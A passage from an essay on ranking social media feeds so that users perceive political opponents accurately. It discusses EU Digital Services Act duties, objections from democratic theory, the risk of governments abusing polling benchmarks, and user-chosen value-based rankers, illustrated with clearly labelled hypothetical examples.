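- Article 34 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks that their services create at least once a year. The list includes harm to fundamental rights and to "civic discourse and electoral processes", and the platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute.
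- Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include changing the recommender system.
- Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a user's interests or behaviour.

None of these articles makes accurate perception of opponents a legal duty. A regulator could argue that widespread mistakes about the other side harm civic discourse, but it would have to show that ranking contributes to those mistakes, and the evidence so far suggests a modest effect. Article 34 also protects freedom of expression and media pluralism, so a company that demoted lawful political posts for the sake of accuracy would have to treat the demotion as a possible risk to those rights. The Act gives platforms a reason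 to study the problem and leaves them considerable freedom in how they respond.

Article 27 also eases some of the worry about manipulation, because a platform that used accuracy as a main criterion would have to say so. Article 38 lets users choose a feed without profiling, but the simplest such feed is chronological, which favours prolific authors. A proportional feed that is the same for everyone might satisfy the article and be more accurate. It would also avoid collecting data on users' political opinions, which European data protection law tightly restricts.

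### A small movement that is right

Suppose 3% of a party's supporters have discovered that a common pipe lining poisons drinking water, and they write 40% of the party's posts about water. A user who reads ten of these posts each week sees four of theirs. If the feed showed their posts in proportion to their share of supporters, she would see about one every three weeks. She would have a more accurate picture of the party, since hardly anyone in it worries about pipes, but she would be less likely to find out that her water is unsafe.

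Many causes that later won general agreement, including the abolition of slavery, started with a few persistent advocates. A feed that shows views in proportion to their existing support gives a new idea little exposure, which makes it harder for the idea to gain supporters.

Some democratic theorists would object more fundamentally, because they think open conflict is essential to democracy and attempts to smooth it over mostly serve people who are already comfortable. This is the agonistic view, and Chantal Mouffe is its best-known proponent. Agonists want opponents to treat each other as adversaries with a right to fight for their views, instead of as enemies to destroy.

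This is a serious problem for rankers that demote anger or reward posts both sides like. Stray and colleagues partly accept the criticism, calling disagreement and conflict a basic feature of democracy. Accuracy ranking is less open to it because it doesn't hide real disagreement. If most of a user's opponents want to abolish a programme she depends on, an accurate feed would show her that. It would also show her how few of them condone violence, which should make it easier to see them as adversaries rather than enemies.

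But an agonist could still reject the idea that a party has a true set of opinions that a feed could show. Activists are trying to change what their party stands for. A feed that shows each view in proportion to its support in last month's poll favours the views the party held then over the ones activists want it to adopt.

The best answer is probably to correct beliefs without removing posts. A platform could leave the campaigners' posts where they are and add a chart showing that 3% of the party shares their concern. Some readers would take the low figure as a reason to ignore the warning, but they would still have read it. However, this approach would probably correct fewer mistaken beliefs than changing the mix of posts.

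### A minority that proportion leaves out

Suppose a bill would close the schools of a religious minority that makes up 2% of a party. Nearly all of the minority opposes the bill, and the rest of the party hardly cares. If a user sees posts by 50 party members chosen at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them belongs to the minority. The user may correctly conclude that most of the party is indifferent to the bill and never learn that the people affected are desperate to stop it.

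Pollsters have a similar problem with small groups, and they often solve it by interviewing extra members and reporting their answers separately. A feed could likewise include extra posts by a minority and label them with the group's real size. The platform would then have to decide which minorities deserve this. No poll can settle that, because it depends on how much each group has at stake.

### A government that calls its critics unrepresentative

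The greatest danger is that a government might use accuracy as an excuse for censorship. In another made-up example, 40% of a country's citizens oppose the government, but only 15% dare to tell pollsters. The government requires feeds to match its official polls. Critics write half of all political posts, but the ranker cuts their share of the political posts shown to 15%. Opponents then see fewer people who agree with them, so more of them keep quiet, and only 12% admit opposition in the next poll.

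Each new poll would seem to confirm that the feed was accurate. Independent pollsters wouldn't solve the problem, because people may be afraid to answer them too. Where citizens can't speak safely, nobody has a reliable benchmark, so a platform shouldn't attempt proportional ranking of political views.

Democratic governments would also be tempted to skew the benchmark. A governing party would gain from choosing which questions it includes, or from defining the public as registered voters when the party's critics are mostly young people who haven't registered. Governments should therefore have no part in choosing the benchmark, even where the constitution would allow it. A platform owner who wanted to please a government could skew the benchmark voluntarily, and American law would probably protect that choice. Outsiders would need to see the benchmark and the ranking rules to notice.

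### Letting users choose

Letting users choose their feed avoids many of these difficulties. Someone who selects an accuracy feed has agreed to its influence, and she could pick a pollster she trusts. Authors still lose some readers, but only those who wanted a different selection of posts. Bluesky already lets people choose feeds built by outsiders, such as MySky.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested a more general kind of control. They took 19 basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tolerance, tradition and achievement. GPT-4o rated how strongly each post on X expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1. A post's score is then:

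Score = Σ (weightₖ × ratingₖ)

If a user sets the weight for tolerance to 1 and for power to −0.5, a post rated 4 for tolerance and 2 for power scores (1 × 4) + (−0.5 × 2) = 3. In the first experiment, 141 people saw pairs of feeds made from their own X posts, one ranked by a value they held strongly and the other by X. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognised their own feed 73% of the time if they had changed one weight, but 62% if they had changed more.

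The new order barely correlated with X's order, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take as a sign that current rankers don't reflect the values users want to see. That goes too far, because sorting posts by almost anything unrelated to engagement would produce the same result. Each person also used the controls in only one session, so the experiments don't show whether people would keep using such a feed.

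A slider for accuracy would be harder to build than one for tolerance, because it would have to score whole feeds instead of single posts. Users also couldn't judge whether a feed was accurate without already knowing what their opponents are like, so they would have to trust whoever built it. A party could offer its supporters an "accurate" feed that showed them the worst of the other side, and many would find it convincing.

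Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise that users may choose feeds that reinforce their existing views. They suggest limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down, for instance to the range most people choose, or mixing in posts that express opposing values but have broad appeal. Either would help, but someone other than the user would again decide part of what the user sees.

Most large platforms don't let outsiders supply rankers, and browser extensions work only on computers. A government could require platforms to accept outside rankers. This requirement might survive in American courts where an accuracy requirement would not, because the Supreme Court in *Moody* mentioned competition law as a legitimate way to widen access to information. The Court also noted that it had upheld rules making cable companies carry local television stations, because the rules were meant to keep those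 stations in business, not to change what viewers heard. No court seems to have decided whether the same reasoning covers rankers.

### Whether the most mistaken users would opt in

The people who most misperceive the other side may be the least likely to choose an accuracy feed. They are often committed partisans who don't know they are mistaken. Also, the feeds that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences contained less content from the other side.

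A made-up example shows how much the default setting could matter. Of 1,000 users, 200 are strong partisans with an average error of 30 points, and the other 800 have an average error of 15. An accuracy feed halves the error of anyone who uses it. If users have to opt in, 2% of the strong partisans and 10% of the others choose it. If it is the default, half of the strong partisans and 90% of the others keep it.

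| | Strong partisans' error | Others' error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy feed | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| Users can opt in | 29.7 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| Default, users can opt out | 22.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |

Under these assumptions, an opt-in feed barely changes the average. Making the feed the default changes it much more, but then the platform is choosing the goal again. The objections about consent also apply again, though less strongly because people can leave the feed.

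The assumptions could be wrong about partisans. They care about politics more than most people, so they may be more willing to try a political setting, and some might enjoy finding out what their opponents think. A platform could test this cheaply by asking a random sample of users to guess a few poll results about the other party, showing them the answers, and then offering them the accuracy feed. Comparing acceptance rates between those who guessed well and those who guessed badly would show whether voluntary feeds can reach the people who most need them.
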